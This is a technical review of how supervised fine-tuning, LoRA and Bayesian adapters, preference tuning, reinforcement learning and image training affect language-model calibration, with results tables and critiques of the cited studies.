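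Training on unknown data looks harmful in one study and helpful in the other, but the results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Kaplan and colleagues tested whether the model still knew unrelated facts, and Wang and colleagues tested whether its confidence on the task matched its accuracy. The training data also differed. Learning one country's capital doesn't help a model work out another's, while practice on difficult science questions can make it better at science questions in general. A single training run could plausibly improve calibration on the trained task and also cause more errors about facts outside it.

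Filtering out known data does not reliably improve calibration. When Wang and colleagues removed 25% of the known examples, calibration improved on the harder part of ARC (a set of school science questions) but got worse on OpenBookQA.

Changing the training target worked better, which supports their explanation. Label smoothing lowers the target for the right answer from 100% to something like 90%, so training no longer pushes the model toward complete certainty. When Wang and colleagues applied it only to examples the model already knew, ECE on OpenBookQA fell from 0.112 to 0.025 and accuracy rose slightly. Applying it to all the data lowered accuracy. In the multilingual study, label smoothing reduced calibration error for every combination of model and training set, with little loss of accuracy.

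Wang and colleagues' models had all been instruction-tuned already, so these experiments show how further fine-tuning affects a finished assistant. They don't measure the effect of the initial fine-tuning of a base model.

### Answers that never express doubt

Example dialogues usually contain confident answers, so a model that imitates thousands of them will give very little probability to phrases such as "I'm not sure". This should most directly affect the confidence a model states in words. It needn't change the relative probabilities of A, B, C and D on a multiple-choice question. None of the experiments above tests the effect of confident examples separately. That would require two training sets with the same facts and questions, one with doubt in the answers and one without.

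Some evidence suggests that the conversational format also affects a model's confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* describes a test in which a model rates how likely an answer is to be right, with the same answer placed in either the model's own turn or the user's. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite a result of this kind from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues (2026), who found that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident when the answer appears as their own. The answer is identical in both cases, so the extra confidence can't reflect better knowledge, but this doesn't show that training on doubt-free answers caused it.

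### How a low-rank adapter works

In a layer of a language model, a weight matrix W turns an input x into an output Wx. Full fine-tuning can change every number in W. LoRA instead trains two thin matrices, A and B, and adds their product to W:

y = Wx + (α/r) × B(Ax)

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the rank r is 8, A maps the 4,096 input numbers to 8, and B maps those 8 back to 4,096. W contains 16.8 million numbers, while A and B together contain 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, about 0.4% as many. The constant α sets the strength of the update. After training, a team can permanently add (α/r)BA to W, and the model runs as fast as the original.

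Even a small, low-rank update can do a lot of harm to calibration. A low rank limits the number of directions in which a layer can change, but not how far it can change in each one. Overconfidence also doesn't need many parameters. Multiplying a model's log-odds by a single number, 3.3, turns a confidence of 0.8 into 0.99.

### Does a small update protect calibration?

The best evidence that LoRA protects calibration comes from Zhu and colleagues. On all three tasks, LLaMA-7B was better calibrated after LoRA than after full fine-tuning on the same data. As they added epochs, ECE often rose by only about 0.001 with LoRA, while the fully fine-tuned model's calibration became visibly worse. One possible reason is that the adapter learned less in the same number of epochs.

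Trojan and Gebala found something closer to a draw. They used RoBERTa, an older model for analysing text, and tasks from the GLUE benchmark such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or a film review is positive. ECE after full fine-tuning and after LoRA was:

| Task | Full fine-tuning | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality (CoLA) | 0.136 | 0.120 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.035 | 0.046 |
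| Does the text answer the question? (QNLI) | 0.072 | 0.036 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 0.111 | 0.088 |
| Does one sentence imply another? (RTE) | 0.104 | 0.124 |

Only the QNLI difference is clearly larger than the variation between random seeds. In a related design, a second network generated the adapter's matrices, A and B. Fixing A at random values and generating only B, which constrains the adapter more tightly, improved calibration in the better version of this design but lowered the task scores.

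LoRA doesn't protect much against forgetting either. Kaplan and colleagues tried several ranks, and accuracy on the held-out known facts ended close to that of full fine-tuning.

These results are compatible with the reports of severe overconfidence in larger models, because they only show that LoRA models are calibrated about as well or as badly as fully fine-tuned ones. The results below, from Wang and colleagues, are for Llama3-8B after ordinary LoRA training. WinoGrande tests whether a model can work out what an ambiguous word refers to, and BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions.

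| Dataset | Training examples | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, small | 580 | 0.780 | 0.205 | 0.985 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,119 | 0.814 | 0.165 | 0.979 |
| WinoGrande, medium | 2,258 | 0.845 | 0.148 | 0.993 |
| OpenBookQA | 4,452 | 0.848 | 0.112 | 0.960 |
| BoolQ | 8,427 | 0.901 | 0.095 | 0.996 |

ECE falls steadily as the datasets get larger, and the last column suggests that this is because accuracy rises rather than because the models become less confident. If a model is overconfident at every level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, average confidence was between 96% and almost 100% on every dataset, large or small, so ECE was close to the error rate. The two WinoGrande rows give the cleanest comparison because they share a task. With about four times as much data, accuracy rose by 6.5 points and ECE fell by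 5.7, so the implied average confidence rose by 0.8 points.

The problem gets worse when the test questions differ from the training questions. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, trained a LoRA adapter for Llama-3.1-8B on OpenBookQA and tested it on college physics. The adapted model got 42% of the questions right and had an ECE of 0.384, so its average confidence could have been as high as 81%. The comparison doesn't include the model before fine-tuning, so some of the gap between confidence and accuracy may have already been there.

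### Averaging over many adapters

Ordinary training produces one A and one B, but with only 600 examples, many different adapters would fit the data about equally well. Their answers tend to match on questions that resemble the training data and differ on others. Bayesian adapters use those differences as a sign of uncertainty.

Instead of a single adapter, training produces a probability distribution q over adapters. It maximizes

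(average log-probability of the training answers under q) − KL(q ‖ prior)

The first term rewards fitting the data. The second is a penalty that grows as q moves away from a broad starting distribution (the prior), and it discourages training from settling on a single adapter. To answer a question, the system draws M adapters from q, runs the model with each, and averages the probabilities:

p(answer | question) ≈ (1/M) × Σ p(answer | question, adapter m)

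For example, if four adapters give an answer probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.30, the averaged confidence is 0.81. If all four give 0.98, it is 0.98. Averaging can therefore separate two answers that a single adapter would rate almost the same, which rescaling that adapter's confidence can't do.

The methods differ mainly in what they treat as uncertain. BLoB learns a mean and a spread for every number in A. Laplace-LoRA trains a normal adapter and estimates the spread afterwards. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) puts the uncertainty into small matrices, 9 by 9 in the main experiments, and generates A and B from them. This adds 0.42 million parameters to an adapter of 4.48 million.

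They report ECE reductions of up to 84%. That figure comes from Llama-2-7B on the small WinoGrande dataset, and the comparison with plain LoRA flatters the method. Temperature scaling alone already removes much of the error:

| ECE on | Plain LoRA | Temperature scaling | Laplace-LoRA | BLoB | Bayesian-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande, small | 0.308 | 0.128 | 0.078 | 0.094 | 0.049 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.261 | 0.046 | 0.075 | 0.096 | 0.092 |
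| ARC-Easy | 0.089 | 0.047 | 0.034 | 0.036 | 0.053 |
| WinoGrande, medium | 0.249 | 0.063 | 0.048 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.098 | 0.072 | 0.035 | 0.038 | 0.057 |
| BoolQ | 0.074 | 0.025 | 0.019 | 0.014 | 0.021 |

Laplace-LoRA, BLoB and Bayesian-LoRA are practically tied, with an average ECE of about 0.05 over the six datasets, and temperature scaling is at 0.06. The gains on larger models were smaller. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, Bayesian-LoRA reduced ECE from 0.122 to 0.058 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 0.090 to 0.063 for a 30-billion-parameter one. Accuracy didn't fall for either model.

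The case for Bayesian-LoRA is stronger on unfamiliar questions. Lin and colleagues trained on OpenBookQA and tested on computer science, engineering, law and health. Average ECE across the four was 0.36 for plain LoRA, 0.18 for temperature scaling, 0.17 for Laplace-LoRA and 0.15 for Bayesian-LoRA. An average gap of 15 points between confidence and accuracy is still too large for a team that wants to treat 80% confidence as an 80% chance of being correct.

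Training took 1.23 times as long as with plain LoRA and used almost no extra memory. The slowdown is larger when the model answers, and it recurs with every answer. Running the model with four sampled adapters, as in the table above, took 2.8 times as long as running it once, and running it with two took 1.5 times as long. BLoB took 6.3 times as long with four.

Zhang and colleagues' own method, DALorRA, is even lighter to train. It treats a rank-8 adapter as the sum of eight simple updates and learns how often to switch each one on. It adds 520 parameters to the whole model and trained faster than plain LoRA in their tests. Answering took six to eight times as long, because the method averages over ten samples. On the small WinoGrande dataset, DALorRA reduced ECE from 0.170 to 0.078, but Laplace-LoRA did better, at 0.042.

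The rankings of these methods depend a good deal on who tests them. Rahmati, Jantre and colleagues (2025) present C-LoRA, an adapter whose uncertainty varies with the input, and report that it consistently beats earlier methods, including BLoB. When Zhang and colleagues tested both on a newer Llama model, C-LoRA had a higher ECE than BLoB in all ten comparisons, though one was nearly a tie.

The argument for averaging also suggests that averaging should help most when data is scarce. Marszałek, Bałazy and colleagues tested this on RoBERTa in *Minimal Ranks, Maximum Confidence* (2025). Their compact Bayesian adapter roughly halved ECE with a tenth of LoRA's parameters, but when they cut the training data, they found no sign that Bayesian learning made the model more robust.

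Nearly all of these comparisons use ECE, so they can't show whether averaging also improves the ranking of answers. Zhang and colleagues do report AUROC on open-ended trivia questions, where DALorRA scored 0.821 and BLoB 0.819, but they give no figure for plain LoRA.

### Adding or merging another adapter

A team might train a Bayesian adapter on one checkpoint and later add a second adapter, for instance to change the assistant's tone. Within one layer, the updates simply add up:

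y = (W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂)x

(This omits the scaling factors.) But the second adapter also changes the inputs to every later layer, and the first adapter learned its distribution without those changes. Its samples might disagree on easy questions or agree on hard ones. The main experiments of Lin, Zhang, Marszałek and their colleagues all use one adapter on the model it was trained with, so they don't test whether the adapter's confidence stays reliable when a second is added.

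Merging is a problem even without a second adapter. Lin and colleagues describe a mode that adds the average adapter to the base weights, so the model runs as fast as it would with plain LoRA. But the merged model has only one set of weights, so there are no differing predictions to average. A team that measures calibration with four samples and then ships the merged version hasn't measured the calibration of the system its customers use.

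## Preference tuning and reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning can damage calibration, but its loss penalizes a model for being confident and wrong. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning mostly lack this penalty. This doesn't prove that these methods break calibration, and Nakkiran and colleagues note that their theory allows a model to stay calibrated through both.

### What the training rewards

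Suppose a model hesitates between two answers, A and B, on a large group of questions that it can't tell apart. A is right on 60% of them and B on the rest. If the model answers A with probability q, cross-entropy loss is lowest at q = 0.6, the calibrated value. The loss is 0.67 there and 1.85 at q = 0.99. Reinforcement learning that pays 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one has an average reward of

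0.6q + 0.4(1 − q) = 0.4 + 0.2q

which grows all the way to q = 1. The calibrated model earns 0.52, and a model that always answers A earns 0.60. Always answering A is a sensible policy for anyone who wants right answers. But A's probability is then 100% whether A is right on 60% of such questions or on 99%.

Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the starting model. If the penalty has strength β, the highest-scoring model multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(average reward/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. A model that started at 60% for A ends at 75% with β = 0.3 and at practically 100% with β = 0.001.

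DPO skips the reward and works directly on pairs of answers. For a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l,

loss = −log σ(β × margin)

margin = log(p(w) / p₀(w)) − log(p(l) / p₀(l))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), p is the probability under the model in training and p₀ the probability under the starting model. The margin measures how far training has shifted the odds towards the preferred answer. When β × margin goes from 2 to 4, the loss falls from 0.127 to 0.018, and it keeps falling however large the margin gets.

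Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) state this as a theorem in *The Alignment Paradox* and conclude that DPO drives a model towards certainty about facts it hasn't learned. The conclusion doesn't follow from the theorem, because the margin can also grow when the rejected answer becomes less likely. If the preferred answer stays at 30% while the rejected one falls from 30% to 0.3%, the margin grows by 4.6 and the model's confidence in the preferred answer doesn't change. The theorem does show that DPO has no natural stopping point, but only experiments can show how it affects confidence.

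Disagreement among the people comparing the answers would give training a stopping point, but the model would not be calibrated there. If 60% of them prefer A to B, the loss is lowest where σ(β × margin) = 0.6. With β = 0.1, a model that initially gave A and B equal probability would then give A a probability of 98%.

### Reward models favour confident wording

In RLHF, the reward comes from a second model, which can be biased. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) took answers from a benchmark for reward models and added random confidence scores, so that each answer appeared once with a score from 7 to 10 and once with a score from 0 to 3. The reward models consistently gave the high-confidence version a higher reward, whether the answer was good or bad. When the researchers gave the worse answer in each pair a high confidence score and the better one a low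 score, the reward models chose the worse answer much more often than before.

They then trained Llama3-8B with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a common RLHF algorithm. The results below are for the model's stated confidence on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, when it answered without reasoning first.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.718 | 0.208 | 0.59 |
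| + ordinary PPO | 0.764 | 0.173 | 0.58 |
| + PPO with prompts that ask for confidence | 0.775 | 0.222 | 0.51 |
| + PPO-M | 0.771 | 0.121 | 0.56 |
| + PPO-C | 0.770 | 0.046 | 0.58 |

Leng and colleagues write that ordinary PPO worsens calibration, but in their results for this model, expected calibration error (ECE) fell in 9 of 12 comparisons, often while accuracy rose. For Mistral-7B, ECE rose in 5 of the 6 comparisons without reasoning, by less than 0.02 each time.

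The third row is much better evidence of harm. In that run, a quarter of the single-turn prompts included an instruction to state confidence, so the biased reward model was scoring those statements too. Accuracy and ECE add up to 0.997, so the model was probably near-certain about almost everything, like the LoRA models above. Its AUROC of 0.51 is barely better than chance. Ordinary PPO used the same reward model without those prompts, so the reward model's bias is the likely cause.

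PPO-M and PPO-C are the researchers' two remedies. PPO-M gives the reward model extra training on answers that differ only in their confidence score. For a preferred answer, the high score should earn more, and for a rejected answer, the low score should. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and corrects the reward during training:

new reward = r + 2 × (r − average) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the reward for the answer without its confidence statement, "average" is a running average of recent rewards, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. An answer that scores one point above average gains 0.8 if the model stated 90% confidence and loses 0.8 if it stated 10%. For an answer one point below average, the signs reverse. Both methods use people's preferences as a stand-in for correctness, so neither needs an answer key.

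Both remedies cut ECE and left scores on a test of conversational quality about the same. But neither improved AUROC on CommonsenseQA, so they mainly lowered the model's stated confidence. PPO-C's reward has the same flaw as the reward in the two-answer example. It is linear in s, so the best policy is to state 100% whenever the answer will probably beat the average and 0% otherwise. A reward based on the Brier score would avoid this.

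### Five model pairs

Huang and colleagues report the most worrying figures on post-training as a whole. They compared base and instruction-tuned versions of five models on 9,758 questions from TriviaQA and 12,509 from PopQA, which asks about people, places and works, many of them obscure. They measured each model's confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities in its most probable answer.

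| Model, base → instruct | Accuracy | High-confidence errors | ECE | Error rate at confidence ≥ 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 97 → 1,366 | 0.097 → 0.378 | 3.9% → 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 50 → 1,768 | 0.042 → 0.400 | 2.6% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 38 → 596 | 0.018 → 0.262 | 2.6% → 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 56 → 560 | 0.017 → 0.264 | 3.2% → 10.5% |
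| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 104 → 2,061 | 0.066 → 0.371 | 3.7% → 23.5% |

High-confidence errors became 10 to 35 times as common. In a typical one, the instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B named Saskatoon, rather than Regina, as the capital of Saskatchewan with a confidence of 0.987. Software marked the answers, but two people checked 500 of the errors and confirmed 493.

The last column, calculated from the paper's counts, shows the error rate among high-confidence answers. This rate rose less sharply than the number of errors because the instruction-tuned models also gave far more right answers with high confidence. In Llama-3.1-8B, high-confidence right answers rose from 1,406 to 4,996, and high-confidence errors rose 16-fold, but the error rate rose only fourfold. That is still bad for a team that sends out every answer with confidence above 0.95 and expects at most 5% of them to be wrong. The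 base models met that standard, but none of the instruction-tuned models did.

Accuracy fell too, by 8 to 11 points. In Llama-3.1-8B, this drop accounts for about 10 points of the 24-point rise in ECE, and higher confidence accounts for the rest.

The instruction-tuned Llama's confidence was still very informative about whether its answers were right. Confidence was above 0.95 for about 49% of its right answers, compared with 5% of its wrong ones. Even using only whether confidence was above 0.95 gives an AUROC of 0.72. Agreement between repeated samples held up much worse in Huang and colleagues' tests of instruction-tuned models.

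### How much of this is the prompt?

The base models saw an instruction and two solved examples, while the instruction-tuned models saw a chat template and no examples. To separate the effect of the template from that of the weights, Huang and colleagues also gave three instruction-tuned models the bare question. The numbers of high-confidence errors were:

| Model | Base, with examples | Instruct, chat template | Instruct, bare question |
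|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Removing the template eliminated 49% of the increase in Mistral-7B, 66% in Qwen3-8B and 85% in Llama-3-8B. The paper attributes most of the increase to the weights, but these results support that only weakly for Mistral-7B and not at all for the other two models.

The remaining increase is still four- to fourteenfold, but the control doesn't show that the weights caused it either. Huang and colleagues describe the bare prompt as identical to the base models' prompt, but in their appendix it lacks the instruction and examples that the base models' prompt includes. A clean test would run both versions of each model on both prompts.

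The counts also vary within the paper. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B makes 38 high-confidence errors in the main comparison, 23 in a breakdown by dataset and 63 in a comparison of training stages. For Qwen3-8B, the increase is 35-fold in the main comparison and 10-fold in the template test. The fall in accuracy is also doubtful, because in the breakdown by dataset, instruction tuning raises Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 32% to 43% on PopQA and from 49% to 62% on TriviaQA. In the same breakdown, only 6% of its high-confidence answers are wrong, rather than 11%.

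Huang and colleagues don't explain these differences, which could come from separate runs with different prompts or marking rules. With the chat template, the increase is at least tenfold in every version, so it seems real. Its exact size, and the claim that post-training made the models less accurate, are much less reliable.

### Which step does the damage?

Tülu 3 is an open post-training recipe whose developers released a version of Llama-3.1-8B after each training stage. Huang and colleagues tested every version.

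| Stage | High-confidence errors | Right answers at ≥ 0.95, share of all questions | Error rate at ≥ 0.95 | Entropy of first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 63 | 6.5% | 4% | 3.6 |
| + supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 13.3% | 8% | 2.8 |
| + DPO | 621 | 21.3% | 12% | 2.2 |
| + reinforcement learning with automatic checks | 852 | 24.6% | 13% | 1.9 |

Errors increased at every step. Supervised fine-tuning quadrupled them, the largest relative increase, while DPO caused the largest absolute increase. Reinforcement learning added another 37%, but its reward came from automatic checks, so a reward model that scored confident wording higher can't explain that increase. Answers were about three tokens long at every stage, so a change in length doesn't explain the trend either. Because each step started from the model produced by the previous one, the results can't show how reinforcement learning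 would affect a model that had never had DPO.

Answer length strongly affected the results of the same test on Zephyr, a chat model built on Mistral-7B. Errors went from 186 in the base model to 13 after supervised fine-tuning and 655 after DPO. The 13 errors are weak evidence of caution, because the fine-tuned model answered in sentences of 10 to 12 tokens, and its uncertainty about wording pulled the geometric mean below 0.95. With a threshold of 0.80, it made slightly more errors than the base model, 1,473 against 1,341.

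Sampled confidence avoids this problem. Nakkiran and colleagues used it to compare training stages on the same Mistral-7B base model and two closely related Zephyr versions, and the version with DPO again came out worst. Two quite different measures therefore show that DPO hurt this family.

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B with supervised fine-tuning, DPO or GRPO, instead of applying the methods in sequence. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same question. Each copy was trained for 1,600 steps on the same examples from seven benchmark tasks. For classification and multiple-choice tasks, confidence was the probability of the chosen label. For maths and trivia, the model judged its own answer with "Yes" or "No", much as in P(True).

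| Average over seven tasks | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

This is close to a real instance of the two-answer example. GRPO gave a reward of 1 for a right label or judgement and 0 for a wrong one, with a penalty strength of only 0.001. Supervised fine-tuning minimized cross-entropy on the same kinds of label. In the second-least-confident tenth of the answers to BoolQ's yes-or-no questions, the supervised model was right on 75%, with an average confidence of 0.755. The GRPO model was right on 72%, with an average confidence that rounds to 1.000.

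Xie and colleagues conclude that GRPO and DPO degraded the model's confidence. However, expected calibration error (ECE) was lower after both methods than in the starting model, which they attribute to better accuracy. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning and gave most of its answers a confidence close to 0 or 1, so its confidence could not become much more extreme. The experiment is good evidence that neither method repairs calibration, but it only weakly indicates what they do to a calibrated model.

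DPO lowered AUROC, with the largest drop on GSM8K maths problems, from 0.773 to 0.629. This may be partly due to the training pairs. For maths and trivia questions, the rejected answer was an empty string, so the pairs did not contrast right answers with wrong ones.

### Capping the margin

If an ever-growing margin is the problem, an obvious fix is to stop rewarding it. Huang and colleagues' version of DPO does this with a cap:

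loss = −log σ(min(β × margin, cap))

cap = 3.8 × e^(−H / log V)

Once a preference pair reaches its cap, it has no further effect on training. The cap depends on the entropy of the starting model's first token and the size of the model's vocabulary. It is 3.8 when the starting model is certain and falls towards 1.4 as the entropy rises, so training pushes less hard on pairs where the starting model was less certain.

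They tested it on the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B with 3,000 preference pairs. The starting model made 1,615 high-confidence errors. Ordinary DPO raised this to 1,630 after one epoch and 2,409 after eight, while accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. With the cap, the model made 1,559 high-confidence errors after eight epochs, 35% fewer than with ordinary DPO, and accuracy stayed at 47.6%.

Training for eight epochs is a stress test. After one epoch, the cap prevented 39 errors, or 2%. It also didn't preserve calibration. Expected calibration error rose from 0.279 after the first epoch to 0.363 after the tenth, compared with 0.410 for ordinary DPO. Nearly all the starting model's errors remained at the end.

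A team can get some of the benefit of the capped version without changing the loss. In one-epoch runs, ordinary DPO produced 1,701 high-confidence errors with β = 0.05 and 1,595 with β = 0.2. The capped version produced 1,593 with β = 0.2. Stopping early and using a larger β seem worth trying first.

### Why some studies found milder effects

Kadavath and colleagues tested an RLHF model trained from one of their base models. It looked very badly calibrated on lettered multiple-choice questions, but temperature scaling with a single temperature of 2.5 largely fixed its calibration on three evaluations.

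The penalty formula suggests why adjusting one number, the temperature, could be enough to restore calibration. With β = 0.3, training turns a calibrated 60% into 75% and a calibrated 80% into 97%. A temperature of 2.5 turns these back into 61% and 79%. Reinforcement learning of this strength acts almost like lowering the temperature, which is easy to reverse. However, Kadavath and colleagues called their test a quick experiment and warned that more intensive training might damage calibration in ways that changing the temperature can't fix.

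Zhu and colleagues also reported a mild result: RLHF did little further harm to a model that had already been through supervised fine-tuning.

The conflict with Huang and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because the studies measured different things. Kadavath and colleagues did find severe miscalibration, but they also found that a simple correction removed most of it. Huang and colleagues counted errors above a fixed confidence threshold. Sharpening every probability uniformly would multiply that count even if the ranking of answers stayed the same, so the count can't show how much of the damage adjusting the temperature would reverse.

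The questions also differed. A multiple-choice question gives the model a few options to compare, while PopQA requires it to name something it may barely have encountered. None of these studies ran both kinds of test on the same model before and after RLHF, so it's hard to tell how much this difference matters.

The amount of training probably matters more. One epoch of DPO on 3,000 pairs added 15 high-confidence errors to an instruction-tuned Mistral-7B, whereas Tülu 3's full DPO stage added 363 to a model that had received only supervised fine-tuning. A study that uses a small amount of preference training, or starts from an already overconfident model, can easily find little further harm.

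Recipes also vary a lot between developers. Among the finished models that Xie and colleagues tested, GLM-4-9B had an ECE of 0.016 to 0.086 on the four classification and multiple-choice tasks, while Gemma-3-4B had an ECE of 0.154 to 0.357. Post-training therefore does not always lead to poor calibration, at least when the model only has to choose a label.

These results suggest that preference tuning and reinforcement learning mostly sharpen a model's probabilities, and that more optimization pressure sharpens them further. Adjusting the temperature can undo much of this sharpening, but it can't reverse a loss of ranking such as the one DPO causes on GSM8K.

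It is unknown whether this holds for the largest current models, because the public reports that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed omit calibration. OpenAI did report on the question for GPT-4 in 2023, and Leng and colleagues cite that report as evidence that RLHF makes models overconfident. A customer can measure how well the finished model is calibrated, but cannot tell how much of its overconfidence came from post-training.

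## Adding images to a language model

Developers usually build a model that answers questions about pictures by extending a finished language model. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes this process for LLaVA, an open vision-language model built on the chat model Vicuna. An image encoder, a network already trained on pictures, turns an image into a list of vectors. A projection layer converts these into the kind of vectors the language model uses for words. Training first updates only the projection layer, then updates it and the language model together on instructions about images. This second stage is called visual fine-tuning.

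Visual fine-tuning changes weights that the model also uses for text-only questions. A team that adds image input can therefore unintentionally change the confidence of the answers customers get to those questions.

Freezing the language model avoids this. According to *NVLM* (2024), Llama 3-V lost no accuracy on text-only benchmarks because its language model stayed frozen, while LLaVA-OneVision 72B and InternVL-2-Llama3-76B lost 6.3 and 6.9 points on average. NVLM's own 72-billion-parameter models gained accuracy after their developers mixed high-quality text into the training data. These figures measure only accuracy, so they don't show whether the models' self-knowledge survived.

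### LLaVA and Vicuna on the same text

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*, measured confidence too. They gave LLaVA-1.5-7B and Vicuna-1.5-7B the same multiple-choice questions from MMLU and ARC, without images.

| Confidence measure | Accuracy, Vicuna → LLaVA | ECE, Vicuna → LLaVA | Rise in ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen option | 53.9% → 39.8% | 0.201 → 0.420 | 0.219 |
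| Semantic entropy | 52.9% → 39.4% | 0.071 → 0.120 | 0.049 |
| Top-k margin | 53.0% → 39.2% | 0.092 → 0.162 | 0.070 |

Semantic entropy measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, and the top-k margin measures how far the most probable token leads its rivals. Expected calibration error (ECE) roughly doubles by all three measures, but the sizes of the increases differ enough to matter in practice. A rise of 0.22 would make an 80% threshold useless, while a team might not notice a rise of 0.05.

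Lower accuracy accounts for most of the 0.22 rise. If both models were overconfident at every confidence level, average confidence rose by 8 points, from 74% for Vicuna to 82% for LLaVA, while accuracy fell by 14 points.

Kim and colleagues also compared Qwen2.5-7B, which had an ECE of 0.034, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which had an ECE of 0.078. This is weak evidence about the effect of adding images, because the first is a base model and the second has had both image training and instruction tuning, which can itself harm calibration.

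### Other tests of the same pair

Other researchers have tested LLaVA and Vicuna on text alone and didn't find a 14-point drop in accuracy. In *Training-Free Mitigation of Language Reasoning Degradation After Multimodal Instruction Tuning*, Ratzlaff, Luo and colleagues (2024) extracted LLaVA's language weights and tested them exactly as they tested Vicuna. Chen and colleagues also compared the two models and measured calibration.

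| Study | Questions | Accuracy, Vicuna → LLaVA | ECE, Vicuna → LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | MMLU and ARC | 53.9% → 39.8% | 0.201 → 0.420 |
| Chen and colleagues | MMLU | 37.5% → 42.1% | 0.213 → 0.224 |
| Chen and colleagues | ARC | 70.0% → 78.5% | 0.033 → 0.022 |
| Ratzlaff and colleagues | MMLU | 48.6% → 49.4% | – |
| Ratzlaff and colleagues | ARC-Easy | 75.5% → 76.2% | – |

For 13-billion-parameter versions, *An Empirical Study of Scaling Instruct-Tuned Large Multimodal Models* (2023) reports 55.8% for Vicuna and 55.0% for LLaVA on MMLU.

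The 14-point drop in accuracy in Kim and colleagues' experiment probably depends on the set-up, for instance on a prompt that suits Vicuna better than LLaVA. If visual fine-tuning had erased the knowledge behind those 14 points, the test of the bare language weights should have shown the loss. *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025) offers a related hypothesis, that apparent forgetting after narrow training is often a bias towards the training task's answer format. In its experiments, the model regained some of the lost performance when it was trained on a different task.

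Image training can still do some harm. Chen and colleagues compared three pairs of models, each on five text datasets. The models in a pair differed only in image training. Expected calibration error (ECE) was lower after image training in 9 of the 15 comparisons, but LLaVA-13B did worse than Vicuna-13B on four of its five datasets, with an average ECE of 0.147 against 0.107. Ratzlaff and colleagues found that a LLaVA model built on Mistral lost accuracy on seven of eight text benchmarks, while the versions built on Vicuna held steady or improved on most. The effect seems to depend a lot on the starting language model.

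### Replacing the picture with words

Kim and colleagues also ran LLaVA on 4,500 questions about photographs, and then replaced each photograph with a detailed description that LLaVA had written. Finally, they used the image generator Stable Diffusion to draw a new picture from each description.

| Input with the question | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy + ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 88.3% | 0.088 | 97% |
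| Description | 72.3% | 0.254 | 98% |
| Regenerated image | 84.4% | 0.149 | 99% |

The regenerated image can't contain more information about the photograph than the description did, apart from typical details that the generator fills in. Yet using it recovered 12 of the 16 lost points of accuracy. LLaVA evidently makes better use of a scene when it is shown rather than described, so lost information can't fully explain the drop in accuracy.

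Kim and colleagues conclude that a visual signal is important for reliable confidence. The last column suggests a simpler explanation. If that column again approximates average confidence, LLaVA was almost certain in all three conditions, and its confidence stayed high when the photograph was removed and accuracy fell.

LLaVA's confidence does depend somewhat on what it is shown, though. It fell when Chen and colleagues added noise to pictures of plants and animals, and rose again as they added sentences describing the organism.

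Adding images to text-only questions made almost no difference. Kim and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to generate an image meant to help with each MMLU and ARC question. Accuracy rose from 39.8% to 40.1%, and expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.420 to 0.395. Blank images mostly had a negligible effect or did harm. These results are some evidence against the idea that LLaVA is poorly calibrated on text because the image is missing.

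### A trained substitute for the picture

Kim and colleagues' remedy is a small network, the Latent Imagination Module, that takes the question as input and produces vectors to put where the image's vectors would go. They froze LLaVA and trained only this module, using 2,000 questions from the MMLU and ARC training sets with the correct option as the target. On the test questions, accuracy rose from 39.8% to 62.2% and ECE fell from 0.420 to 0.037.

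Much of this gain probably comes from training on the same kind of question. The module took LLaVA 8 points above Vicuna, so it did more than restore what image training might have removed. Its training loss rewards the right option, as an ordinary adapter's would, and doesn't refer to pictures. Kim and colleagues also tried filling the image slots with zeros, spaces and random vectors. None of these reproduced the gain, but none had been trained. The study did not include a control using an ordinary adapter of similar size, trained on the same 2,000 questions.

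Temperature scaling, with its single parameter fitted on 500 questions, reduced ECE to 0.095. This reduction was 85% as large as the module's, but accuracy stayed at 39.8%.

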